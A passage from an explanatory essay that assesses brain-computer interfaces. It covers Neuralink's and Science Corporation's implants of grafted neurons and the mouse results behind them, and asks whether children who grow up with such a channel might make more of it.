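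The proteins would probably have to enter neurons through gene therapy. According to Core Memory, no current gene therapy could spread widely enough through the brain, and a dose for an adult would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. The evidence for writing with ultrasound and added genes still comes from animals, mainly mice and rats that detected an event or changed how they moved. Subsense, another start-up, hopes to avoid surgery with nanoparticles that people would inhale through the nose. The inventor Ray Kurzweil joined the company in September 2026 (Oreskovic, *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup*, 2026), but his support does not show that the method works.

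Interfaces that use living neurons are further along. On 17 November 2026, the US patent office granted Neuralink a patent on an interface that would place lab-grown neurons on the surface of the cortex, according to Inside BCI's *Neuralink is granted a US patent on a brain interface* (2026). Over several weeks, the neurons would grow into the brain and form synapses there. A camera would read the graft by recording which cells glow, and a light would write to it by making cells fire, so no wire would have to enter the tissue.

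Neuralink tested both reading and writing in mice with grafted neurons. In the reading test, 11 mice used the activity of these neurons to raise or lower a tone, and as a group they beat chance by the third day of training. In the writing test, only three of seven mice reached the required performance, after 21 days on average. The two tasks differed, so the numbers don't measure how much harder writing is. Neuralink attributes the failures to how few of the grafted cells took up the gene that makes them sensitive to light. It has not disclosed whether it is still working on the method.

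Two of the patent's inventors, Max Hodak and Alan Mardinly, later founded Science Corporation, which is developing a similar interface. In *Optogenetic stimulation of a cortical biohybrid implant guides goal directed behavior*, Brown, Zappitelli and colleagues placed about 90,000 mouse neurons in tiny wells, one per well, and laid them on the cortex. Three weeks later, about half the wells still held labelled neurons. Five of nine mice learned to report when light switched the implanted neurons on, and did so as quickly as mice whose own neurons were sensitive to light. Inside BCI reports that Hodak hopes to test a device in a person within 16 months.

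Science Corporation argues that a million grafted neurons might form more than a billion synapses, and that this is very different from counting electrodes. The argument is good as far as tissue damage is concerned, and natural synapses may also excite the brain more gently than current does. But a million neurons provide at most a million separate controls, because when light makes a grafted neuron fire, all of its thousand or so synapses act together, wherever they grew. In the equation *r* = *Bu*, *B* would have at most a million columns instead of a hundred. That would greatly enlarge the range of possible patterns, but the experimenter would still have to learn what each one does. The wells were 10 micrometres across, so a single layer of a million would also cover at least a square centimetre.

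The mice in Brown's experiment detected an event, which is the simplest kind of content. Electrodes began no further ahead, and grafts might improve faster. Grafts are a promising answer to the problems of recruitment and damage, but there is no evidence yet on whether they can deliver specific content.

### Starting in childhood

A modest channel might become much more useful if a person grew up with it. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's work on superintelligence, wants to delay having children until Neuralink or a similar technology can augment their intelligence, according to Olson. Nobody has tested whether growing up with such a channel makes it more useful, but there is evidence that young brains can adapt to very unusual inputs.

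In 2000, Mriganka Sur's group at MIT reported on ferrets that had been operated on soon after birth so that visual nerve fibres grew into the auditory pathway of one hemisphere. The ferrets learned to go to one side for a light and to the other for a sound, using the normally wired parts of their brains. When a light then reached only the rewired auditory cortex, they mostly went to the side they had learned for light. Deaf children also tend to learn spoken language better if they receive cochlear implants in their first few years rather than later.

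Krista and Tatiana Hogan, Canadian twins born in 2006 with joined heads and a bridge of tissue between their brains, are an even closer case. Their family and doctors report that each can sense some of what the other sees or feels. Researchers have published few formal tests, but the twins may show that two brains can share sensations if they develop together.

In all these cases, the young brain received a signal with a rich natural structure. The ferrets' fibres came from a working eye, living tissue connects the twins, and a cochlear implant follows the ear's existing map of pitch. A few hundred electrodes in association cortex would give the brain far less to learn from. The child would also need another sense to learn what the signals meant. If a third of the electrodes fail within a decade, the child would face repeated brain surgery before being old enough to consent.
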